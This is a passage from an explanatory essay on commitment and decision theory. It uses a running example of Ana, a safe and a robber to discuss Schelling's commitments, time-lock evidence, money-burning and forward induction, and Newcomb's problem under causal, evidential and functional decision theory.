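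Destroying the only key would deter the robber too, but Ana would lose 10,000 dollars for certain, as much as he would have taken. The danger to her life might justify even that if she had no alternative, but the bank's arrangement gives the same protection for 500. Burning some of the notes works badly as a deterrent. If she burned 3,000, he could still make 6,000 by attacking, and she would have to burn more than 9,000 to make the trip unprofitable. (Burning money can also affect people by signalling what one will do next, which is a separate matter.)

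### What the robber has to know

Schelling calls a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. He mentions lorries with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, and compares them with the time locks on bank vaults. Pharmacies in Ontario keep narcotics in safes that open only some minutes after someone enters the code, and the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Signage highlighting the use of time-delayed safes to secure narcotics* describes the prominent signs that go with them.

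The robber must also believe that Ana has no key. Her saying so proves nothing, because anyone facing a robber would say the same. Schelling remarks that a person can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not just by saying so. Ana's task is harder because she has to show that she doesn't have something, and the robber may suspect that there is a spare key in the kitchen. A safe with a visible timer on the door would be better evidence than an empty key hook.

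The arrangement also won't help if the person who made it can easily undo it. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and offer him a little money to cancel the bet. The third party would probably agree, since he gets nothing if the house sells for 16,000. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that the seller can't afford to track them all down. Likewise, if the bank would release the key after a phone call, the robber would make Ana call. Ontario's rules for pharmacies forbid override codes and keys that bypass the delay, according to Blue Line's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies*.

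Finally, the arrangement has to be in place before the other side moves. If Ana throws the key out of the window when the robber is already in the hall, he has already paid his 1,000 dollars and may take his anger out on her. Schelling borrows the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law for the last moment when someone can still prevent a collision. A driver who visibly can no longer stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who must give way, but if the other driver can no longer stop either, they crash.

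Sometimes a protection works only if nobody can opt out of it. With a compulsory secret ballot, voters can't prove how they voted, so threatening them is pointless. If secrecy were optional, someone making threats could demand that they give it up. An optional delay on a safe has the same weakness, because a robber can order the owner to switch it off. Schelling sees a similar rationale for an old English law that severely punished people for buying off pirates who raided the coast.

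### Giving up options to be trusted

The other party need not be an enemy. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, because nobody would lend to a borrower who could ignore the debt. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner but fear that she will go to the police, and she may be desperate to promise that she won't. Schelling suggests that she could commit some act in front of him that he could later use to blackmail her, so that he could safely release her.

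Destroying a resource can serve the same purpose. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may each fear that the other will cheat. If they cannot enforce the agreement, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness. Each then loses something it might have wanted, but no longer has to rely on the other's word.

### Evidence from time locks

Robbers seem to respond to measures like Ana's. Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, studied a state agency with about 430 betting outlets in Victoria. The agency introduced time-locked cash boxes in late 1980, limited the cash in each drawer to 500 Australian dollars a year later, and fitted time locks to the main safes in late 1987. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures, and only shops in very low-risk country areas went without them.

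Robberies of the shops fell from 47 in 1980 to 20 in 1981 and 11 in 1983. Between 1980 and 1983, robberies of banks rose from 44 to 104, and those of other commercial premises from 343 to 400. The drawer limit came too late to explain much of the fall in 1981, so the cash boxes probably caused some of it. But robberies of other premises also fell that year, and nobody assigned the boxes at random. The shops had 28 robberies in 1987, when robberies were high everywhere, and 14 in 1988, when the other figures also fell.

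Clarke and McGrath estimate that by the end of 1986 the cash boxes had saved just over 250,000 Australian dollars more than the 360,000 they cost. They call the calculation crude. They assume that without the boxes, robberies of the shops would have followed the trend elsewhere, and they leave out the inconvenience to staff and customers, which corresponds to Ana's 500 dollars.

Their review of American studies is mostly encouraging. Exact fares and locked safes on buses almost ended robberies of drivers in New York and 18 other cities. In a study of convenience stores, most robbers said they would not take the risk for less than 100 dollars, which is the calculation Ana wants her robber to make. In Florida, however, stores with signs about drop safes or time-release safes were no less likely to be robbed than other stores. Robbers may not have believed the signs, or the signs may have gone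 up in stores that robbers already favoured.

Recent Canadian figures show large falls in pharmacy robberies, but the comparisons are weaker. Global News (2024) reports that Toronto had 10 pharmacy robberies in the first months of 2024, after the safes were introduced, down from 60 in the same months of 2023. In neighbouring Peel, Peel Regional Police's *Crime Prevention Week* (2025) credits the safes and signs with helping to cut robberies by 59 per cent in 2023 and a further 75 per cent in 2024. But these falls followed rises of 234 per cent in 2021 and 400 per cent in 2022, so part of the drop may have been the end of an unusual surge. Taken together, these changes mean Peel still had about 70 per cent more pharmacy robberies in 2024 than in 2020.

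American chains report similar results. The Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) cites falls of 76 per cent at Walgreens and 70 per cent at CVS stores in Indianapolis. Like the Canadian figures, these have no control group to show what would have happened without the safes.

A robber who finds one target closed may also go elsewhere. Clarke and McGrath mention a small rise in robberies on the New York subway after buses introduced exact fares, though Clarke found no sign that robbers in Victoria had moved between banks and other premises. If Ana's robber goes next door, she is still better off by 9,500 dollars, but her neighbour may lose as much as she gains.

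### When the commitment backfires

The safes do not deter every robber. Peel police say that three quarters of the pharmacy robberies attempted in 2025, as of early November, had failed, so the safes were protecting the drugs even when robbers came. In insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*, the pharmacist Jakleen Abdelmalak warns that robbers are often already anxious, and that making them wait could put staff in more danger. This is the harm that made Ana's arrangement a bad choice when q was high.

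Two sides can also commit themselves at the same time. If El Dorado lands troops and burns its own bridge on the same night as Atlantis, neither army can retreat, and they fight the battle both had hoped to avoid. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, where an offer is binding once signed. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale.

Suppose the house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer and 15,000 to the seller. If neither commits, they will settle on 17,500. The buyer could commit to paying no more than 16,000, or the seller to taking no less than 19,000. If s is the chance that the seller commits, the buyer's expected gains are:

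- Committing: (1 − s) × 4,000
- Staying flexible: (1 − s) × 2,500 + s × 1,000

Committing is better if s is below 60 per cent. The same calculation applies to the seller, so if each thinks the other will probably stay flexible, both will commit and lose a sale worth 5,000 dollars to them together. Schelling adds that people who recognise this danger may hold back from committing. Someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't stop him from committing.

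Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes a commitment that fails because the opponent makes a mistake. Two people on a desert island can't hide their intentions from each other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The bomber can see this, so he has no reason to threaten him. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If both act as they are disposed to, the other man ignores the threat and the bomber kills them both.

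Circumstances can also change. In a later version of the story, a rescue party has just landed, and the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. His habit of ignoring threats, which may have saved his life before, will now kill him. Ana's arrangement could fail if she needed the money for an operation tomorrow and the safe took a week to open. The 500 dollars is an average over all the days when she might want the money, and her loss on a bad day could be far greater.

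Such risks are a reason to make the commitment as narrow as possible. An exception for emergencies would help Ana, as it would with a lock against her own impatience, but only if the robber couldn't exploit it, for instance by posing as a hospital.

### Making oneself irrational on purpose

Once Ana's time lock has shut the safe for a week, she cannot open it, so she makes no irrational choice in refusing. Similarly, troops with no bridge to retreat across act rationally when they fight, because fighting is their best remaining option. Philosophers find it harder to assess commitments that change the person but leave the option available.

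Schelling observes that a person could in principle escape extortion by drugging his brain, having his assets impounded, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. Parfit's story of the father who drugs himself to defeat a robber, discussed earlier, is an example of the first method. The father could still open his safe, but threats no longer influence him. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is in no state to report the number of the robber's car. The father might harm his children himself before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and the risk from the robber is much greater.

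Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier agreed that taking the drug is rational, but they long disputed whether the father's later acts are rational too. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest to have. He also pointed out that the father's crazy behaviour helps him, because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. If so, the behaviour is rational on any ordinary view.

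Parfit answers with a version of the story in which the robber sees the father take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the father does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. The father then beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being insane still protects the father, but these acts do only harm. On Gauthier's view they would still be rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

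The case of the man with the coconut raises a similar problem for Gauthier. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the fatal threat would be rational, because the man had good reason to acquire the habit of ignoring threats. He later required that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring the habit had made his life go better. But if the habit once saved his life, the man does have reason to believe this, so Gauthier's view still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die with his rescuers on the beach.

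Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be good for the agent at the time he acts on it. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But this version would undermine Gauthier's larger aim of showing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for the person who keeps them. Being trustworthy helps a person when he is making an agreement, but it may no longer help him when he could secretly break it.

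Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one can't consistently call the retaliation irrational. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed, and Parfit sides with Lewis. The father's state of mind protects him, and his acts are an unwelcome side effect of it. He can accept that side effect for the sake of safety without thinking that it was sensible to burn the manuscripts.

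Parfit's reply seems right for acts that do no good. But it means the father can't avoid irrationality, because he would be irrational not to take the drug and will act irrationally if he does. Some people object that a theory of rationality can't demand the impossible. Parfit accepts the result because the situation makes it impossible for the father to act rationally throughout. The father would not have needed the drug if he had owned a safe with a time lock and a sign on the door saying so.

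## Destroying money to signal what one will do next

Burning notes was a poor way for Ana to deter a robber because it didn't commit her to anything; she could still do everything she could do before. But someone who watches her burn money may be able to work out what she will do next and adjust his plans, which is sometimes worth more to her than the notes.

Suppose Ana and her brother want to go on holiday together. Tonight each must book either the coast or the mountains, and they can't talk first. Ana prefers the coast and her brother the mountains, but neither would enjoy a holiday alone. The payoffs below are in units of 100 dollars.

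| | Brother books the coast | Brother books the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Ana books the coast | Ana 5, brother 1 | 0 each |
| Ana books the mountains | 0 each | Ana 1, brother 5 |

If both book the coast, neither would have done better by booking something else, and the same is true if both book the mountains. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. If each insists on their favourite, both get nothing. We can't use backward induction to predict which equilibrium will occur, because nobody moves last.

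Suppose that before they book, Ana can take 200 dollars from the safe and burn it while her brother watches. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) analyses a game with these payoffs and concludes that she will get her best outcome without burning anything.

### Ruling out strategies round by round

A strategy is a complete plan. Ana has four, because she can burn the money or not and then book either place. Her brother's strategy is a choice of what to book if she burns the money and what to book if she doesn't. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the other person does, and is sometimes better. Ben-Porath and Dekel delete the dominated strategies, then delete any that are dominated in the game that remains, and repeat until no strategy is dominated.

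1. Burning the money and then booking the mountains gives Ana −1 at best. Booking the mountains without burning gives her at least 0, so she rules out the first plan.
2. Her brother can now infer that if she burns the money, she will book the coast. Following her there gives him 1 and going to the mountains gives him 0, so he rules out any plan to answer burning with the mountains.
3. Ana can therefore be sure of 5 − 2 = 3 if she burns the money and books the coast. Booking the mountains without burning gives her at most 1, so she rules that out too.
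4. She will now book the coast whether or not she burns the money, so her brother books the coast in both cases.
5. Burning gives Ana 3 and not burning gives her 5, so she keeps her 200 dollars.

In the first two rounds, the reasoning is that burning money would be a waste if she were going to the mountains, so her brother should take it as a signal that she isn't. In the later rounds, the same reasoning applies to her decision not to burn it. She passed up a sure 3, which makes sense only if she expects more than 3, and she can get that only at the coast.

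Forward induction, a term from the game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, means inferring what a player will do next from what that player has already given up. In their example, the first player can take a payoff of 2 and leave, or stay and play a game like the one above. If she stays, the second player should infer that she is aiming for 5, since she would not have turned down 2 to get 1.

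Ana benefits from having an extra option that she never uses, whereas Atlantis benefited from losing the option to retreat. The third of the six conditions fails in both cases because other people react to the menu of options, but Ana is better off with the larger menu because of how her brother reacts to it. If the theory is right, she should let him see the notes and the matches but not burn the notes.

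Ben-Porath and Dekel credit van Damme's *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* (1988; journal version 1989) with a similar example, which they discovered only after drafting their own paper. Shimoji's *On forward induction in money-burning games* (2002) shows that the result doesn't depend on deleting weakly dominated strategies. Extensive-form rationalizability, another way of working out what rational players could do at each stage of a game, gives the same unique outcome.

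### How much she must be able to burn

Ana's game works with any amount between about 17 and 400 dollars, not just 200. If she burns nothing and books the coast with probability 1/6 and the mountains with probability 5/6, she expects 5/6 of a unit whatever her brother does. The first round works if she burns more than 1/6 of a unit, or about 17 dollars, because going to the mountains then leaves her with less than 5/6. The third round works if burning the money and going to the coast leaves her with more than 1 unit, which is true for any amount below 400 dollars.

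Destroying the only key to the safe would cost her 10,000 dollars, far more than any holiday is worth to her. Doing so would make no sense whichever place she meant to book, so her brother could infer nothing about her plans from it.

Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general result for two-player games with finitely many actions. The result applies when one player strictly prefers one outcome to every other, and the other player's action in that outcome is his only best response to hers. Only she can burn money, and she must be able to burn any multiple of some amount smaller than the gap between her best and second-best payoffs. Under these conditions, repeatedly deleting all weakly dominated strategies leaves a single outcome, in which she burns nothing and gets what she most wants.

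Being able to burn only one particular amount is not always enough, even when the players want the same thing. Suppose a holiday together is worth 90 dollars to each player at the coast and 72 in the mountains. Ana can guarantee herself an average of 40 by choosing at random in the right proportions. Burning money therefore rules out the mountains only if it leaves her with no more than 40 there, so she has to burn at least 32. That leaves her with at most 58 at the coast, which is less than the 72 she might get in the mountains without burning anything, so the third round fails.

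She can get around this if she can burn either 17 or 34 dollars. Burning 34 and going to the mountains would leave her with at most 38, so burning 34 signals the coast and guarantees her 56. Burning 17 and going to the mountains would leave her with at most 55, which is less than 56, so burning 17 also signals the coast and guarantees her 73. That is more than the 72 she could get in the mountains without burning anything, so even burning nothing signals the coast. But her brother has to follow a longer argument than before, and a mistake at any step breaks it.

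### When the other player can burn money too

In the original game, suppose Ana's brother also has 200 dollars and can burn it after seeing what she does. If he burns it, she should infer that he is going to the mountains, because he would otherwise end up with −1. He can therefore be sure of 3 by burning it. If he doesn't, she should infer that he expects more than 3, which again means he is going to the mountains. He gets his best outcome whatever she burned earlier. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that the player who can burn money last has the advantage.

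The same problem affects Kohlberg and Mertens's example. If the second player can burn 2 units after the first player turns down her safe payoff of 2, he can bring about the outcome that gives her only 1, so she should take the safe payoff. If Ana gives something up to show what she intends, she also has to make sure that her brother can't do the same in response.

If both players can burn money at the same time, they may actually burn some. *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context* (Van Damme, 1990) considers two firms that simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone makes a profit of 1, but both lose money if both enter. If only the first firm can run a wasteful advertising campaign, costing less than 1, it captures the market without advertising, just as Ana gets her holiday at the coast.

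Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 1 to whichever captures it. When both can advertise, forward induction rules out every equilibrium in which neither does. In the one symmetric equilibrium that survives, each firm advertises with a probability of 1 minus the cost of a campaign. If a campaign costs 0.4, each firm advertises 60 per cent of the time, and a firm that advertises has a 40 per cent chance of being the only one. Its expected gain from advertising is then 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 = 0, so the firms waste enough on signals that neither expects to profit.

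### Signals of what kind of person one is

People also destroy resources to reveal facts about themselves. In Michael Spence's model of education, employers can't tell skilled workers from unskilled ones, but studying is easier for the skilled ones. In the version that Ben-Porath and Dekel use, a skilled worker is worth 2 to a firm and an unskilled worker is worth 1. A unit of education costs the skilled worker 0.5 and the unskilled worker 1. It teaches neither anything useful.

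If firms pay 2 to workers with one unit of education and 1 to everyone else, the skilled worker gains 1 in wages for an effort of 0.5, so she studies. The unskilled worker would gain nothing overall, so he doesn't. The signal works because studying takes the skilled worker less effort, but she still has to make that effort. Ana's signal about the holiday depends instead on what she will do afterwards, and in theory it costs her nothing.

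A signal about what one is like is also harder to counter than a signal about what one will do. If Ana burns money to prove to a landlord that she is rich, he can't make her poorer by burning his own. But whether she goes to the coast depends on what she expects her brother to do, and he can change that expectation by burning money too. Ben-Porath and Dekel therefore consider signals about future actions much less reliable than signals about a person's type, meaning a fact about her that she can't choose at the time.

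The same act can signal both a player's type and what she will do next. Ben-Porath and Dekel alter Spence's model so that the worker and the firm each name a wage at the same time, and the worker gets the job only if the firm offers at least what she asks for. If wages go up in steps of 0.1, forward induction selects an outcome in which the skilled worker studies for one unit and gets 1.9, while the unskilled worker doesn't study and gets 0.9. The ability to waste effort on education also lets workers signal how much they will ask for, so they capture nearly all of their value to the firm.

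Burning money can signal resolve or weakness, depending on when a person chose her strategy. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes a defender who may or may not be resolved to resist an attack. If the defender knows which she is before choosing, the resolved type burns just enough money to stop the unresolved type from imitating it. If she can commit to a strategy before finding out, the cheapest way to keep the two types distinguishable is for the rarer type to burn money. So if most defenders are resolved, the unresolved type burns money, and doing so is a sign of weakness.

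### What people do in experiments

Huck and Müller (2005) ran the earliest direct test, using a game like Ana's. The first mover gained substantially from having the chance to burn money when players moved in sequence, but not when they saw the whole game as one table of strategies and payoffs. Reasoning that uses only the strategies and payoffs should give the same answer in both cases.

Forward induction may not explain the first movers' advantage either. Only about 6 per cent of them burned money, and Huck and Müller found that going first was an advantage even when the first move was a choice between two identical games. Players may treat whoever moves first as entitled to the better outcome. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, nevertheless count the sequential version as support for Ben-Porath and Dekel's prediction.

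A later experiment in Wrocław, with 96 students, tried to separate the two explanations. Each player chose a large or a small set of shapes on a screen and earned money for the shapes they received. A pair did best by choosing different sets, but each player wanted the large one. After practice rounds, the first mover chose between two versions of the game, one of which paid her one point less whatever happened, so choosing it amounted to burning a point. In a control group, the first mover pressed one of two keys without knowing which version it would select, so the second mover could not infer any intention from the result.

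When first movers could choose whether to burn the point, they burned it in 37.5 per cent of trials. After burning it, they got their preferred outcome 38 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when they kept it. Burning had a much weaker effect on both players' choices in the control group, so the advantage did not come only from moving first.

The researchers also tracked the eyes of one participant in each group of six. When the first mover had chosen deliberately, second movers looked at the rejected version in 62.5 per cent of trials, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. Those who looked responded more strongly to burning. We would expect this if they were considering what the first mover had given up, but only 16 people used the eye tracker.

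These results support the first two rounds of the argument better than the rest. In theory, nobody should burn the point, and a first mover who keeps it should get the outcome she wants. But in half of the trials in which she kept it, the other player got the large set and she got the small one. The second movers may have taken her keeping the point as a sign that she would give in, or they may not have followed the argument that far.

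People understood the signal often enough to change the outcome, but not often enough to make up for the burned point. Ignoring the deductions common to both versions, the first mover received 7 points for her preferred outcome, 5 if she took the small set and the other player took the large one, and 4 if they chose the same set. First movers who kept the point averaged about 4.85. Those who burned it would have averaged only about 4.76 after losing the point, even if they had earned 5 every time they missed their preferred outcome.

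There is better evidence that an unused option can help when both players want the same outcome. Blume and colleagues had 250 people play a game with one safe action and one risky action. Each player earned 200 points more if both took the risky action than if both took the safe one, but a player who took the risky action alone earned nothing. In most groups, each player could first send a message announcing an action, and the researchers varied the price of sending it.

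| Cost of a message, in points | Share announcing the risky action | Share taking the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

When messages cost 10 or 100 points, most players sent none but still took the risky action, from the first round on. A player who would have settled for the safe outcome had a reason to pay for a message, so her silence suggested that she already expected the better outcome. At 300 points, a message cost more than a player could gain by sending it, so her silence revealed nothing about what she expected.

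In this experiment, unlike in Ana's game, both players can spend money, the messages contain words, and neither player has to accept the other's favourite. Blume and colleagues note that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies yields almost no prediction here. To explain the results, they need a stronger form of forward induction, in which players start by expecting a particular equilibrium and ask why anyone would depart from it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people learn from what others chose not to spend, but it doesn't confirm that they go through the five rounds of reasoning in Ben-Porath and Dekel's game.

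### Whether Ana should light the match

Ben-Porath and Dekel mention the economist Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people do not see some costly signals, such as burning money, as relevant to the game. Ana's brother might watch her burn 200 dollars, worry about her health, and conclude nothing about the holiday. If he might misunderstand the signal, she has to compare what he would probably do in each case.

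Let x be the chance that he books the coast if she burns nothing, and y the chance if she burns 200 dollars. If she would book the coast either way, burning the money is worth 5y − 2 to her and keeping it is worth 5x, so she should burn it only if that raises the chance by more than 40 percentage points. In theory, burning 20 dollars sends the same signal, and it would need to raise the chance by only 4 points. She should therefore burn the smallest amount that he would notice and understand.

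She should also check whether she can show her intentions without destroying anything. If she can book the coast first and send her brother a receipt for a ticket she can't cancel, his best response is to join her, and she gets the full 5. Burning money is worth considering only if she can't do that and can't reach an agreement with him.

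## Giving up options when one's choice has been predicted

Ana's robber responded to what she was able to do, and her brother responded to what he saw her burn. Other people might predict what she will choose and finish acting on that prediction before she chooses. The fourth of the six conditions excluded such cases by assuming that no relevant fact depends on a prediction of her choice.

Suppose Ana's safe has a glass door and holds 1,000 dollars, and a sealed box stands beside it. She can take the box and either leave the safe shut or open it too. Yesterday a forecaster, who is right about such choices 99 per cent of the time, put 1,000,000 dollars in the box if he expected her to leave the safe shut, and nothing if he expected her to open it. Ana knows all this, and nobody can change what is in the box now.

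| | He expected her to leave the safe shut | He expected her to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves the safe shut | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Ana opens the safe | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the usual version, the 1,000 dollars is in a transparent box rather than a safe, so philosophers call the two choices one-boxing and two-boxing. Whatever the forecaster did, Ana gets 1,000 dollars more by opening the safe. But people who open the safe nearly always find the box empty, and people who leave it shut nearly always find a million dollars in the box.

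### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories of rational choice disagree about what Ana should do, although both tell her to maximise expected utility. They differ over which probabilities she should use. If K stands for each state the box might be in, full or empty, then the formulas in Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* give an act A these values:

- Evidential value: Σ P(K given A) × u(A, K)
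- Causal value: Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

An evidential decision theorist uses the probability she would give to each state if she learned that she had done A. With dollars standing for utility, her sums are:

- Leaving the safe shut: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Opening it: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She leaves the safe shut. A causal decision theorist instead counts only what her act would bring about. Nothing she does today can fill or empty the box, so she uses the same probability p that it is full for both acts. Leaving the safe shut is then worth p × 1,000,000 and opening it is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so she opens it whatever p is. The forecaster can follow this reasoning too, so the causal decision theorist expects to find the box empty.

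The case for causal theory is stronger in an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer. An evidential theorist who would enjoy smoking avoids it, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up the pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer. Causal theorists think that someone who leaves the safe shut makes the same mistake.

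Some evidential theorists reply that a person who already knows how much she wants to smoke would learn nothing more by smoking. But the same reasoning can lead them to open the safe.

### The price of the option before and after the forecast

Suppose Ana can pay to have the only key to the safe destroyed before the forecaster studies her. If she is a causal theorist, she knows that she will open the safe if she can, so with the key she expects 11,000 dollars. Without it she will have to leave the safe shut, and the forecaster will almost certainly foresee this, so she expects 990,000. She should therefore pay up to the difference, 979,000 dollars, to lose an option worth 1,000. Destroying the key was a very expensive way to deter a robber, but it is worthwhile here because most of the money at stake is outside the safe.

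A milder act would work just as well. Ana could sign a contract requiring her to pay a friend 1,500 dollars if she opened the safe. Opening it would then cost her 500 dollars overall, whatever was in the box, so she would leave it shut and never have to pay.

If a causal theorist is asked after the forecaster has filled the box, she will pay nothing to have the key destroyed, and will want at least 1,000 dollars to part with it, because destroying the key helps cause the box to be full only if it is done beforehand. An evidential theorist would pay nothing at either time, because she would leave the safe shut anyway.

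Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar comparison to argue that the forecaster differs from the lesion. Before the forecast, a causal theorist would gladly sign a contract that stopped her from opening the safe. But she would reject a contract that stopped her from smoking, since it would not lower her risk of cancer.

The forecaster only has to be slightly more accurate than chance. If he is right with probability R, losing the key in advance is worth (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars to a causal theorist. That is $199,000 if R is 60 per cent, and it is positive whenever R is above 50.05 per cent. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that moderately accurate forecasters could exist with present technology. They might predict people's choices from statistical patterns involving age, school grades or place of birth.

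But a forecaster who looked only at such facts would not notice that Ana had destroyed her key. His forecast would stay the same, and she would be 1,000 dollars poorer. The figure of 979,000 dollars is correct only if he takes the missing key into account. Neal holds that people facing this kind of forecaster should take both boxes, as causal theory recommends.

Neal thinks that near-perfect forecasts would require simulating Ana's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which identifies a mind by how it works rather than what it is made of, the simulated Ana would be conscious and could not tell that she was simulated. Suppose that Ana thinks she is equally likely to be the real Ana or the simulated one, and that both want the real Ana to be rich. If she leaves the safe shut, she has an even chance of causing the forecaster to put in a million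 dollars and an even chance of giving up 1,000 dollars. A causal theorist would then choose to leave the safe shut, so she would have no reason to pay anyone to destroy the key.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory, under which Ana would leave the safe shut but smoke. Someone who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two calculators will both show 7,336 if people use them to add 6,288 and 1,048, even though neither affects the other. A good forecaster is like the second calculator, because he has worked out what Ana's way of deciding leads her to choose.

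When she imagines opening the safe, she therefore also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the box empty. Her expected values are 990,000 and 11,000, the same as an evidential theorist's. A lesion doesn't work out what anyone will decide, so when she imagines smoking, she keeps her risk of cancer fixed, as a causal theorist would.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people who follow functional decision theory never need to bind themselves, because they already act in whatever way they would have wanted to commit to. Binding oneself requires foresight and can use a lot of resources. If they are right, Ana can keep the key and still get the full benefit of destroying it.

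### Parfit's hitchhiker

The theories' recommendations differ in another way in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit. Suppose Ana is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from her safe when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

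Once she is in the city, a causal theorist will not pay, because paying can no longer help her. An evidential theorist won't pay either. She already knows that she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news. If they foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. A functional theorist pays, because she reasons that if her way of deciding led to a refusal, he would probably have left her behind. The expected losses in the desert are:

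- Someone who will pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990
- Someone who will refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

A causal or evidential theorist should therefore be willing to give up as much as 979,010 dollars to lose the power to refuse. But destroying the key would be fatal, because the driver wants the money in the safe. Ana needs to give him the key or make a promise that a court will enforce, as Schelling's corporation can because it has the "right" to be sued.

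Ana would be safer here if she understood herself less well. If she wrongly expected to pay, her promise would be sincere, so she would get the lift and then keep the money. She would do worse with a driver who judged whether she would actually pay instead of whether she was sincere.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the driver's story if the box is made of glass and the forecaster fills it only if he expects Ana to leave the safe shut even when she can see the million. A functional theorist who sees the million still leaves the 1,000 dollars in the safe. Many people find this absurd but think that Ana should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because each story makes different things vivid, and because cheating a rescuer also seems immoral.

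Causal and evidential theorists both open the safe when they see a full glass box, so they rarely see one. An evidential theorist may also pay to avoid learning what is in the boxes. In Gallow's example, she is choosing between two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see inside them. She values choosing without his information at 90 dollars and choosing with it at 20, so she will let the game's producers take 60 dollars from him to keep him quiet, although he would be better off if she listened.

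Being able to pay can also harm an evidential theorist. Suppose there is a rumour that Ana's house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest forecaster who knows the truth writes to ask for 1,000 dollars. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an evidential theorist who gets the letter pays because her paying would show that the house is sound, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites.

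If the chance of termites is 10 per cent and the forecaster is never wrong, she has a 90 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars in this way. So before any letter arrives, she should pay up to 900 dollars to put her money out of reach. The table shows the most, in dollars, that each kind of theorist would pay to lose an option.

| Option, and when she could lose it | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
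|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the safe, before the forecast | 979,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the safe, after the forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the safe when the box is glass, before the forecast | 979,000 | 979,000 | 0 |
| Refusing to pay the driver, while in the desert | 979,010 | 979,010 | 0 |
| Paying the letter-writer, before the letter | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are a strong argument for functional theory, but they depend on a method that nobody has fully worked out. Ana has to judge what else would be different if a fixed function had a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 did not add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to make such judgments. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the theory is too vague to give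 real recommendations, and that those its supporters draw from it are extremely implausible.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz maintains in a review that taking both boxes is rational, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests treating LessWrong-style decision theories as theories of commitment. That would remove some of the disagreement, because a causal theorist also wishes she could commit herself before the forecast.

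### Paying to avoid a bad offer

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist wins less than she might have, but she doesn't lose anything she already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes an offer on which she loses money. A seller offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, and Ana may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted Ana would not buy. The seller's predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

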